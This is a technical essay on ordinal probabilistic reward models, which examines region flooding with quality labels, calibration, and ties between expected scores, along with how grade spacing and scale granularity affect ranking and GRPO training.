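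Both tests also compare each distribution only with a single label for the response's rough quality, so they can't show whether a wide or two-peaked distribution matches a real division among annotators. The language model's bias toward certain digits could produce such a shape by itself, for example if it writes 7 and 9 more often than 8. Training on pairs would correct this only where it led to wrong predictions about which response wins.

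## Anchoring the distribution with good, normal and bad labels

Preference pairs don't specify where on the 1-to-9 scale a response belongs. Further versions of OPRM therefore train on pairs in which each response is also labelled good, normal or bad. Training moves each response's probability towards the part of the scale that matches its label.

### Restricting the sum to the labelled levels

The first method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, region tuning, uses the three regions from OPRM's prompt: 1 to 3 for bad, 4 to 6 for normal and 7 to 9 for good. It keeps OPRM's preference sum but counts only the combinations of levels that match both labels:

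P = Σᵢ p_c(i) · Σⱼ p_r(j), with i in the chosen response's region, j in the rejected response's region, and i > j

If the chosen response is good and the rejected one bad, every level from 7 to 9 is above every level from 1 to 3. The condition i > j then always holds, and the sum becomes a product:

P = [p_c(7) + p_c(8) + p_c(9)] · [p_r(1) + p_r(2) + p_r(3)]

The loss, −log P, is the sum of the negative logarithms of the two brackets. An ordinary three-class classifier that judged the two responses separately would have the same loss. For pairs with different labels, region tuning is therefore plain classification and no longer compares the responses.

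Two responses with the same label are still compared. If both are good, only three combinations count as correct: 8 over 7, 9 over 7 and 9 over 8. The loss is the classification loss for both responses plus a penalty if they are tied or in the wrong order within the region.

Good, normal and bad labels tie the distributions to absolute quality levels, which preference pairs alone don't do. The loss for an unlabelled pair can stay the same when both distributions move up or down by the same number of levels. If the pair is labelled, that shift moves probability out of the labelled regions and raises the loss.

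The drawback is that the loss for a good–bad pair doesn't depend on where in its region a response lies. For the chosen response,

∂P/∂p_c(k) = p_r(1) + p_r(2) + p_r(3) for k = 7, 8 or 9, and 0 for all other levels

The derivative is the same for all three good levels, so moving probability from 7 to 9 does not improve the objective. Under the unrestricted objective, such a move raises P whenever the two distributions overlap at the levels it crosses.

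### Flooding the region

Region flooding restores some of this push by counting more combinations. On a grid with the chosen response's levels on one side and the rejected response's on the other, the combinations for a good–bad pair form a square of nine cells. The OPRM paper expands this square into a triangle, which it shows in a drawing without giving a formula. It compares the expansion to breadth-first search, which explores a grid outwards from a starting point.

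The smallest triangle that contains the square fits this description well. For a good–bad pair, it starts at the best combination, 9 against 1, and extends four steps outwards, which is just far enough to include 7 against 3. The same rule gives triangles of equal size for the other two kinds of pair with different labels:

| Labels (chosen, rejected) | Combinations in region tuning | Combinations after flooding, as reconstructed |
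|---|---|---|
| Good, bad | 9: chosen 7–9, rejected 1–3 | 15: chosen at least four levels higher |
| Good, normal | 9: chosen 7–9, rejected 4–6 | 15: both from 4 to 9, chosen higher |
| Normal, bad | 9: chosen 4–6, rejected 1–3 | 15: both from 1 to 6, chosen higher |
| Same label | 3: both in that region, chosen higher | 3: unchanged |

A triangle that always reached the grid's diagonal would be simpler, but it would allow all 36 winning combinations for a good–bad pair, so the labels would have no effect. It would also conflict with the paper's statement that less certain labels should have larger regions.

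Suppose the chosen response is good and has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 on levels 6 to 9. The rejected response is bad and has the same probabilities on levels 1 to 4. The chosen response is certain to score higher, so the unrestricted loss is 0 and training would stop. Region tuning gives P = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, for a loss of 0.45, and the flooded triangle gives P = 0.84, for a loss of 0.17. The table shows the resulting push on the logits of the chosen response.

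| Level | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Derivative of P, region tuning | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Push, region tuning | −0.20 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Derivative of P, flooding | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Push, flooding | −0.08 | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Region tuning raises levels 7 and 8 equally. Flooding lowers 7 slightly and raises 8 and 9, because 7 is not the required four levels above the rejected response's level 4. This effect lasts only while the rejected response has some probability just outside the bad region. Once all of that response's probability lies on levels 1 to 3, the derivatives for 7, 8 and 9 are equal again.

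Flooding also weakens the anchoring. In this reconstruction, the loss is 0 for a good response at level 5 and a bad one at level 1, and also for a good response at level 9 and a bad one at level 5. Good–bad pairs therefore set a minimum gap, but each response can still move by up to four levels. Other pairs have to narrow that range, especially pairs of two good or two bad responses, which flooding leaves unchanged.

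An ablation suggests that flooding is worth this cost for ranking. The OPRM paper tested the 32-billion-parameter model on the five parts of PPE Correctness with and without flooding:

| Test | Pairs only | Labels, no flooding | Labels and flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 71.2 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| MATH | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 |
| GPQA | 57.9 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 66.2 | 64.3 | 67.2 |
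| IFEval (instruction following) | 62.2 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| Average | 66.1 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

Without flooding, the labels improved results on mathematics but worsened them on the other four tests, and overall performance fell slightly. This is plausible if training on pairs with different labels amounts to classification, because the preference then adds no information beyond the two labels.

### Combining labelled and unlabelled pairs

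A developer can mix labelled and unlabelled pairs in one training run. The model's output is the same for both, and only the set of counted combinations changes. An unlabelled pair uses all 36 winning combinations, and a labelled pair uses the smaller set for its labels.

The same idea could handle uncertain labels. If annotators can't decide whether a response is good or normal, the developer could count the combinations for both labels. A response that might belong to any of the three levels would then be equivalent to an unlabelled one. The OPRM paper proposes this as future work but doesn't test it. The loss would not penalise either plausible label, but the model would not learn how often annotators choose each one, because any split of the probability between good and normal would fit the label equally well. Training on the annotators' individual labels would preserve that information.

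### Where the labels came from

The general training data consists of about 130,000 examples, mostly from two public preference datasets, Skywork Reward Preference 80K and UltraFeedback Binarized Preferences. GPT-4o scored each response on several qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The developers averaged the scores and used fixed intervals to convert each average into a good, normal or bad label. For mathematics and code, they also compared responses with known correct answers and changed the label of any wrong response to bad. They couldn't check every label on more subjective tasks.

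The OPRM paper then removes pairs whose labels contradict the preference, such as a normal chosen response with a good rejected one. It reports a contradiction rate below 0.1%, which is surprisingly low given that GPT-4o picks the wrong response in about 13% of RewardBench's pairs. Having only three levels would hide many such disagreements by giving both responses the same label, but probably not nearly all of them. The labels may therefore be less independent of the preferences than the description suggests.

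For role-play conversations, the six experts judged each response on staying in character, moving the story forward, language quality and immersion. At least two of them had to agree on a label.

Other researchers would need access to the labels to check the labels' quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* announced in its conference abstract that the models, data and code would be released. ritzzai's *OPRM*, the developers' collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains eight models, one with and one without region flooding at each of four sizes, but no dataset of quality labels.

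### Mixed effects on ranking

Adding the labels raised accuracy on PPE Correctness and lowered it on RewardBench at every model size. Each cell gives the accuracy without and then with region flooding tuning, the full method, which uses both labels and flooding.

| Model | PPE Correctness | RMB | RewardBench | RewardBench, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 61.3 → 62.4 | 71.5 → 70.1 | 87.8 → 86.2 | 92.2 → 86.5 |
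| 14B | 64.3 → 65.6 | 73.8 → 72.8 | 89.3 → 87.3 | 96.2 → 84.6 |
| 32B | 66.1 → 67.3 | 75.6 → 74.8 | 91.3 → 88.9 | 96.7 → 88.4 |
| 72B | 64.3 → 66.4 | 73.5 → 74.2 | 89.3 → 89.1 | 93.0 → 87.1 |

Scores on PPE Preference also rose, by 0.4 to 1.2 points for the three smaller models. But those models' averages over all four benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the labels didn't make OPRM better at ranking in general.

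The gains on PPE Correctness are modest, and some depend on a single test. The largest is 2.1 points, for the 72-billion-parameter model. Three quarters of that gain comes from code, where the version without labels scored only 54.1, well below the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The gains in mathematics are more consistent, ranging from 1.2 to 3.6 points across all four model sizes.

The OPRM paper suggests that noisy labels explain the uneven results. GPT-4o's labels should be reliable where the developers could check answers, as in PPE Correctness, and less reliable elsewhere. The RewardBench results don't fit this explanation. Nearly all of the decline is in the reasoning part, which covers mathematics and code, the subjects in which the developers corrected the labels. Scores on the harder chat questions rose at every model size, by 0.2 to 3.1 points, and safety scores rose for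 three of the four models.

On RMB, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models lost 2 to 3 points on harmlessness and gained slightly on helpfulness, which is somewhat more consistent with poor labels for unsafe responses. But the same two models improved on RewardBench's safety questions.

The developers support their explanation with the role-play experiment, in which expert labels did improve the results. But role-play differs from the general data in subject and test measures as well as in the source of the labels, so the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly. A direct test would retrain the same model after experts had relabeled part of the general data, or after GPT-4o's labels had replaced the experts' in the role-play data. The paper includes neither experiment.

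The cause of the drop in reasoning scores is unclear. Leaked test material may have inflated the original scores, but both versions were trained on essentially the same preference pairs, so leakage should have raised the scores of both.

### A classifier trained on the same labels

The developers used their three-class classifiers to separate the benefit of region flooding from the benefit of having labels at all. These are the results on each benchmark, with the 32-billion-parameter OPRM for comparison:

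| Method | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, most probable class | 71.0 | 43.9 | 46.6 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| Classifier, weighted average of classes | 85.4 | 61.5 | 64.3 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| OPRM with region flooding | 88.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

In its text, the OPRM paper reverses the first two results and states that the classifier did better when it used only the most probable class. This must be a slip, because later in the same sentence the paper argues that ranking needs continuous scores, and the table supports that claim.

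The paper attributes the remaining 3.3-point difference to region flooding. But a standard classification loss uses only the labels, even if the dataset also contains preferences, whereas OPRM also learns which of two good responses people preferred. The gap may therefore come from the extra preference information rather than from how region flooding combines it with the labels.

OPRM trained on preferences alone averaged 74.2% on the same benchmarks. Adding the labels barely changed this average, and replacing the preferences with labels lowered it by more than 3 points. Most of the model's ability to rank responses to the same prompt seems to come from the preferences.

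### Expert labels for role-play

In the role-play experiment, the developers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 31,000 expert-labelled examples. They trained a second set of models on the same examples plus an equal number of unlabelled general preference pairs. The test set contains 500 questions with five to ten responses each.

The overall score averages four measures: pairwise accuracy, how often the highest-scoring response is good, how often it is good or normal, and how often the lowest-scoring response is bad.

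| Method | Role-play data only | General pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted using the labels | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with region flooding | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The labels helped in both settings, by 1.1 and 2.1 points, but some of this could be chance. With 500 questions, the share whose top response is good has a standard error of about 2 points, although differences between models on the same questions are less noisy.

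The OPRM paper calls its second baseline "Bradley–Terry with margin", but the formula multiplies the loss by a weight of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how far apart the two labels are. These weights improved the Bradley–Terry model by 0.7 and 1.6 points, almost as much as region flooding improved OPRM. A developer with good, normal and bad labels could therefore get much of the ranking benefit without using a distribution over quality levels.

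The general pairs helped every method, including the plain Bradley–Terry model. The mixed experiment shows that labelled and unlabelled pairs work well together, which is useful when labels are expensive. It doesn't show how few labels are enough, because the amount of labelled role-play data stayed the same.

The test also provides little evidence about the normal level. The scores for random guessing imply that about 69% of the test responses are bad, 26% are good and 6% are normal, so the task is mostly to separate good from bad. All four measures compare responses to the same question, so they don't test whether the labels made the scores meaningful in absolute terms.

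### Calibration

The calibration experiment, which groups the nine levels into bad, normal and good, does depend on the absolute level. The OPRM paper measures the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by their stated confidence:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and n is the total. If predictions with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, their group contributes a gap of 20 points. With ten groups, the results on RewardBench were as follows:

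| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before training | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| OPRM, pairs only | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| OPRM with region flooding | 90.9% | 5.2% |

These accuracies seem to conflict with the main results, where the same two versions of OPRM scored 91.3% and 88.9% on RewardBench. The likely explanation is that the calibration table measures how often a model assigns a single response to the right quality level, while the main table measures how often it ranks a pair correctly. The paper doesn't say this, and it even cites the calibration table as evidence of better ranking. But a difference in task would explain why region flooding is ahead in one table and behind in the other, since quality labels should help most with assigning quality levels.

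On this reading, the labels clearly improved the model's use of the three levels. But the improvement in calibration partly comes from learning GPT-4o's labelling tendencies, because GPT-4o helped produce both the training and test labels. For example, if GPT-4o rates confident but wrong explanations too highly, a model that copies this can still appear well calibrated.

A low ECE also doesn't require much ability to judge quality. If half the responses are good and half are bad, a model that gives every response a 50% chance of being good has an ECE of 0. The rise in accuracy from 81.0% to 90.9% is therefore an important part of the evidence.

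The experiment leaves out two useful comparisons. The first is region tuning without flooding. For pairs with different labels, the unflooded loss is a classification loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs. The flooded loss doesn't have this property, so flooding could have made calibration worse than the labels alone would. The second is a simple correction after training, using a few hundred labelled responses to choose better cut-offs between bad, normal and good for the OPRM trained only on pairs. If that came close to 90.9%, there would be less reason to put the labels into training and accept the drop in reasoning.

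### How far the scores become absolute

The clearest evidence about absolute quality comes from a test on 100 good and 100 bad responses that experts selected, because it compares scores across prompts. Training on pairs alone had already put most of them on the correct side of 5 (above for good responses, below for bad ones). Region flooding moved the good responses to between 7 and 9 and the bad ones to between 1 and 3.

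Three worked examples in the OPRM paper show how this affects a threshold. The questions are about the area of a rectangle, a rule for exponents and English grammar. The rejected response is wrong in the first two, but both responses to the grammar question are correct.

| Response | Bradley–Terry | OPRM, pairs only | OPRM with region flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, correct | 0.03 | 7.04 | 8.06 |
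| Rectangle, wrong | −2.70 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Exponents, correct | −0.96 | 7.85 | 8.03 |
| Exponents, wrong | −0.39 | 3.84 | 2.05 |
| Grammar, chosen (correct) | 0.24 | 8.08 | 8.81 |
| Grammar, rejected (correct) | −1.12 | 6.76 | 8.14 |

No threshold on the Bradley–Terry scores separates the correct responses from the wrong ones, because the wrong answer about exponents scores higher than two correct responses. A threshold of 5 separates them for both versions of OPRM, and region flooding leaves a wider gap between the two groups. Region flooding also raises the rejected grammar response from 6.76 to 8.14, into the good range, although training on a preference pair tends to lower the rejected response's score.

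But the developers chose these three examples, and the 200 expert-selected responses are all clearly good or clearly bad. Neither test covers responses near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, where filtering is hardest.

The labels also define only the boundaries between regions. The label "good" places a response somewhere from 7 to 9, but doesn't determine whether it should be a 7 or a 9. Its position within the region comes from comparisons with other responses and from the language model's own use of the digits. A developer who wants to keep good responses can therefore justify a cut between 6 and 7 much better than a cut at 8.5.

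The total probability of levels 7 to 9 is better than the expected score for finding responses that are likely to be good. A response with 60% on level 7 and 40% on level 3 has an expected score of 5.4. A response with 100% on level 6 has a higher expected score, although it has no chance of being good.

The zero point depends on who made the labels. In the general data, "good" means that GPT-4o's average score fell within an interval the developers had chosen. A stricter interval would lower the scores of borderline responses even if their quality stayed the same. In role-play, "good" reflects the experts' standards, and the model's prompt also contains different grading criteria. An 8 for a role-play response and an 8 for a proof therefore may not represent the same quality, even if each score agrees with its own labels.

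No one has tested whether the anchor carries over to a new domain. In the mixed experiment, the role-play data had labels and the general data didn't, but the developers tested the model only on role-play. A useful test would train the model with labels in one domain and only preference pairs in another, then check the scores in the second. The loss would still allow scores in the unlabelled domain to move up or down, so their level would depend on how far the network generalises from the labelled examples. A developer would need at least a small labelled sample from the new domain to check this before relying on a threshold there.

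## What is lost when quality is cut into levels

Even when a reward model outputs a distribution over quality levels, a developer usually needs a single score for each response, and much of what is lost depends on how the developer computes it. Taking the most probable level discards information that an expected score keeps. But an expected score assumes equal steps between levels, and it still cannot go above the top level or below the bottom one.

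### Ties from taking the likeliest level

A generative grader that writes its most probable digit reports the likeliest level and nothing else. Here are two responses on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Second response | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |

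Both responses get a 4, although the first is clearly better. If we draw a level from each response's distribution, the first response's level is higher 55% of the time, equal 39% of the time and lower 6% of the time.

The most likely level can also jump after a small shift in probability. If a model puts 51% on level 3 and 49% on level 9, the grade is 3. Swapping the two percentages changes the grade to 9 but only raises the expected score from 5.94 to 6.06.

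*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an ablation in which OPRM lost between 8.7 and 17.5 points of accuracy when it used the most likely level instead of the expected score. The paper attributes the drop to ties, but the size of the drop depends on how ties are scored. The paper's three-class classifier got 43.9% on PPE Preference when it used the most probable class, which is below the 50% that guessing would give, so the paper probably counts every tie as an error. Breaking ties at random would get about half of them right and make the drop smaller.

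Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and three smaller language models as judges, without training them further. They counted ties as half right. The expected score beat the most likely level in 92 of 120 cases. These cases covered judging one response or two, with and without a written explanation. The table gives the accuracy of two of the judges when they graded single responses from 1 to 9 without an explanation. MT-Bench contains human comparisons of chatbot responses, and the table uses only the pairs on which the human judges were unanimous.

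| Score | GPT-4o, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest level | 84.0 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 71.9 |
| Median level | 84.6 | 73.6 | 80.2 | 73.9 |
| Expected score, rounded | 85.2 | 75.0 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Expected score | 88.0 | 79.3 | 83.2 | 81.5 |
| Probability of winning | 87.8 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 81.4 |

Rounding the expected score to a whole level loses most of its advantage over the most likely level. Ties explain nearly all of that advantage. GPT-4o's most likely level was the same for both responses in 17% of RewardBench's pairs, and the expected score ranked 72% of those pairs correctly. Compared with giving each tie half credit, this accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points between the two methods. For Llama, 35% of pairs were tied and the expected score ranked 69% of them correctly, which accounts for 6.7 of 7.1 points.

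An expected score can only help if the distribution has some spread. When GPT-4o wrote a short explanation before grading RewardBench responses, the average standard deviation of its grades fell from 10.3% of the scale's range to 3.9%. For Llama, the expected score's advantage on RewardBench shrank from 7.1 to 3.1 points. The explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning, so the grade probabilities reflect only that line. Sampling several explanations restores some of the variation.

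*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead measured consistency, by counting how often a judge's grades for individual responses conflicted with its own pairwise comparisons of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the two conflicted on 23.3% of pairs with whole-number grades from 1 to 5, and on 14.9% with expected scores on a 100-point scale.

Some of that improvement is automatic, because equal grades count as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner. Breaking ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts without judging quality any better. The accuracy results are stronger evidence that the fractions contain information.

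*TrustJudge* also proves that two distributions can have the same most likely level but different expected scores. But expected scores also lose information, since a response that is certain to be a 5 and one that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 9 both have an expected score of 5.

### Unequal steps between levels

Suppose response A is certain to be a 4, and response B has a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being a 5. The expected scores are 4.0 and 3.8, so A ranks higher. If level 5 is worth 6, B averages 4.2 and ranks higher. B ranks higher whenever level 5 is worth more than 5.5, and a developer can't determine that value from ordered labels alone.

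Some rankings don't depend on the spacing at all, and a developer can find them by comparing running totals:

| Probability of this level or lower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response in the tie example | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Second response in the tie example | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the tie example, the first response's total is never above the second's, so the first response has the higher expected score for any values that keep the levels in order. The totals for A and B cross between levels 3 and 4, so their ranking depends on the spacing between the values.

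Ranking by the probability of winning avoids the problem. This method draws a level from each response's distribution, counts a tie as half a win, and ranks the response that wins more often higher. A beats B 60% of the time, whatever a level 5 is worth. Wang, Zhang and Choi point out that only methods based on averages are sensitive to the spacing. When GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B graded without an explanation, ranking by average and ranking by probability of winning differed in accuracy by at most 0.4 points on the nine-level scale and 0.7 points on a 99-level scale. Assuming equal steps therefore seems to do little harm for ranking pairs from these benchmarks.

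The probability of winning does not reflect how badly a response loses. If one response is certain to score 5 and another has a 51% chance of scoring 6 and a 49% chance of scoring 1, the second wins more often. Most developers would still want the first, which has an expected score of 5, compared with 3.55 for the second.

It can also produce circular rankings. Take three responses that each have a one-third chance of three levels:

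| Response | Possible levels | Expected score | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Q, in 5 of 9 combinations |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | R, in 5 of 9 combinations |
| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | P, in 5 of 9 combinations |

Zap and colleagues avoid circular rankings in games by averaging an action's probability of winning over all the other available actions. This gives each action a single number, but that number changes when the alternatives change. For best-of-N, the averaging would add negligible computation, because the reward model runs once per response and the comparisons are simple sums over stored distributions.

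Their reason for giving up numerical rewards also applies to quality levels. In a medical setting, averaging numerical rewards lets enough cured patients make up for a dead one, and whoever sets the numbers decides how many are enough. A developer who codes a dangerous answer as 1 and an excellent one as 9 makes a similar decision, perhaps without noticing.

The spacing between quality levels matters more in reinforcement learning than in ranking. GRPO's normalisation cancels a constant added to every reward or a multiplier applied to all of them, but it doesn't correct uneven spacing. For three responses with rewards of 3, 4 and 5, the normalised rewards are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the best response is worth 6 instead of 5, they become −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. Training would then make the middle response less likely, whereas with a top reward of 5 it would not push that response in either direction.

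### The top and bottom of the scale

A Bradley–Terry score has no upper limit, while OPRM's expected score can't exceed 9. A limit becomes a problem when many responses deserve the top level, because whole-number grades give no way to choose among them. If one in five of a policy's responses deserves the top level, best-of-4 has an 18% chance of producing at least two such candidates. With best-of-32, the chance is 99%, and the average number is more than six.

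Expected scores can separate two responses that share the same most likely level, but only through the small probabilities on other levels. A response with 99% on level 9 and 1% on level 8 scores 8.990, while one with 99.8% on level 9 and 0.2% on level 1 scores 8.984. Near the top of the scale, the score mostly reflects how little probability the reward model assigns to something being wrong, so a safe, ordinary answer may score higher than an outstanding one that is slightly unusual.

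Rounding can make different scores tie again. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so storing scores in this format rounds both 8.97 and 8.99 to 9.

The same crowding happens late in reinforcement learning, once most of the policy's responses are good. OPRM's training objective may add to it by pushing chosen responses towards the top of the scale. A developer could make the top level harder to reach by changing its description and labels, but that would leave fewer levels for telling weak responses apart.

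The OPRM results don't show how serious this is. They include tests that select from up to 32 responses, but don't show how the quality of the selected response changes as that number grows.

There is related evidence from reward models for generated images. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model whether an image matched its prompt well and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training with the Bradley–Terry loss, this model was 2 points less accurate at predicting human preferences than one with an ordinary numerical output layer. They conclude that using this probability as the reward limits how well the model can fit preferences.

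The range of the score could explain much of the shortfall. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the Bradley–Terry model can never predict a preference with more than σ(1), or 73%, confidence. The loss for a pair therefore can't fall below 0.31, and training keeps pushing hard to widen the score gap in pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Multiplying the probability by 10 before computing the loss would raise the confidence limit to over 99.9%. The experiment is a reason to avoid combining a narrow score range with this loss. OPRM avoids the problem because its preference probability can approach 1.

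### How many levels, and where to cut

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* tests OPRM on one other scale, with levels 0 to 9 divided unevenly into bad (0 to 3), normal (4 and 5) and good (6 to 9). The 32-billion-parameter model trained with region flooding on this scale scored 73.8 overall, compared with 73.9 for the standard version, and no single benchmark score changed by more than 0.5 points. The paper concludes that the method doesn't depend on where the boundaries are.

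That conclusion is broader than the test supports. Ten levels are hardly finer than nine. The new regions changed which digits stand for "good", but apparently not which responses had that label, so the model mainly had to learn new names for the same three groups. Moving the line between good and normal responses would be a more demanding test. The experiment also changed the number of levels and their placement at the same time, so their effects could have cancelled out. The benchmarks don't test acceptance thresholds, which the new boundaries could affect.

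If a model used K levels equally often, two unrelated responses would tie with probability 1/K, which is 33% for three levels, 11% for nine and 1% for 99. Real models use some levels far more than others. Llama's tie rate on a nine-level scale is 35%, about what three equally used levels would give, though part of the reason may be that two responses to the same prompt are more alike than unrelated ones.

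Wang, Zhang and Choi compared nine levels with 99. These are the RewardBench accuracies:

| Score | GPT-4o, 9 levels | GPT-4o, 99 levels | Llama-3.1-8B, 9 levels | Llama-3.1-8B, 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest level | 84.0 | 81.7 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Expected score, rounded | 85.2 | 86.5 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| Expected score | 88.0 | 86.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 |

The finer scale helped only the rounded score. An expected score can already fall between levels, and using 99 levels did not improve it. The most likely level didn't improve either, and for GPT-4o the share of ties rose from 17% to 20%, probably because the judge kept giving the same few numbers, such as 85 and 90.

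The most likely level also depends on how the developer divides the scale. Suppose a model gives a response a 40% chance of being good, 30% of being normal and 30% of being bad. "Good" is the most likely level. If the developer splits "good" into two levels with 20% each, "normal" and "bad" tie as the most likely, even though the model's assessment of the response hasn't changed.

Results on consistency favour a finer scale more clearly. *TrustJudge* includes an ablation that seems to add each change separately to whole-number grades from 1 to 5. On that reading, the share of pairs with a conflict was:

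| Judge | 5 levels, whole grade | 5 levels, expected score | 100 levels, whole grade | 100 levels, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 26.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 17.1% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 25.5% | 24.0% | 22.6% |

Here, the finer scale reduced conflicts even when expected scores were used. This doesn't necessarily contradict the accuracy results, because five levels are coarser than nine and a consistent judge can still be wrong. Together, the two studies suggest that five levels may be too few and that using many more than nine adds little benefit.

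The formula printed in *TrustJudge* is a poor basis for setting a threshold because it applies the softmax function to probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, instead of to logits. On a 100-point scale, a response certain to deserve a 90 would score 51.2 before rescaling, and one certain to deserve a 10 would score 49.8. These two responses are still in the right order, so the conflict rates may be valid. The code may also differ from the formula.

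Wang, Song and colleagues also used the scores to train policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's responses to reference responses on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2. Replacing five-point grades with expected scores on a 100-point scale raised this win rate from 20.9% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.1% to 18.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. After a correction for length, the gains were 1.4 and 1.7 points, about the size of the sampling error. The paper's text gives the gains over five-point grades as 16.2 and 10.7 points, but those are the gains over the models before DPO.

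Giving a judge more options can also make it less accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B write an explanation and then compare two responses directly. Its RewardBench accuracy was 74.2% when it could choose only better or worse, 73.2% when it could also choose a tie, and 70.0% when it rated the strength of its preference on a five-point scale.

### Equal grades in reinforcement learning

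If every response in a GRPO group gets a 7, every normalised reward is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) goes further for rewards that are only right or wrong. The standard deviation of the group is then itself the measure of how much the prompt can teach. With k correct responses out of G, it is

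√(k(G − k)) / G

For a group of eight, that is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for a single correct response and 0 when all eight agree.

How often a whole group ties depends on how concentrated the grades are. If a share p of the policy's responses to a prompt would get the same grade, all eight get it with probability p⁸:

| Share of responses with the same grade | Chance that all eight get it |
|---|---|
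| 60% | 2% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

Whole-number grades therefore lose little while the policy's responses vary in quality, but they lose much more once most responses are at the top of the scale. There seem to be no measurements of this loss with real reward models. The tie rates of 17% and 35% for pairs don't measure it, because all eight responses in a group get the same grade less often than two responses drawn from that group.

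Expected scores almost never tie exactly, but GRPO treats tiny differences between them as if they were large. Scores of 8.90, 8.92, 8.94 and 8.96 produce the same normalised rewards as scores of 3, 5, 7 and 9: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Whether this helps depends on how noisy the scores are. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models each observed reward as the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If a response's true reward lies a distance d from the group's average, its normalised reward has the right sign with probability

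Φ(d / (σ · √(1 − 1/G)))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. With eight responses and an error of 0.1, a response that is 0.2 above the average gets a push in the right direction 98% of the time. For one that is 0.02 above the average, the figure is 58%, barely better than a coin toss.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a case where fine-grained rewards went wrong. It compares two rewards for training language models to recommend items. The right-or-wrong reward is 1 if at least one person named the recommended item and 0 otherwise, and the other reward is the share of people who named it. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the standard deviation used as the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51, from 0.33 to 0.5. With shares, an item that one person out of 40 named can get as strong a push as one that all 40 named.

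One run with shares diverged after about 850 steps, when a measure of the policy's drift rose from 0.6 to 47. A different model, with a control on length, trained normally on the same kind of reward and did about as well as it did with the simpler reward. The paper therefore describes the amplification as a worst case.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch, instead of one group, keeps small differences small. In the recommendation experiments, the share reward kept improving with this change, although scaling by group worked better for a model with two billion parameters. Another option is to treat differences below a tolerance as ties. *TrustJudge* recommends a small positive tolerance. For reinforcement learning, it would be natural to base the tolerance on the reward model's noise. Whole-number grades also suppress small differences, but a difference of 0.02 can still change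 the grade if it crosses a boundary, while scores that differ by 0.9 can receive the same grade.

### Penalising a wide distribution

An expected score hides how uncertain the reward model is. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes, as future work, to subtract a penalty:

r(x, y) = Σₛ s · p(s | x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

Here u is a measure of uncertainty, such as the variance or entropy of the distribution, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. If two responses had the same average, the user would get the one whose quality is more predictable.

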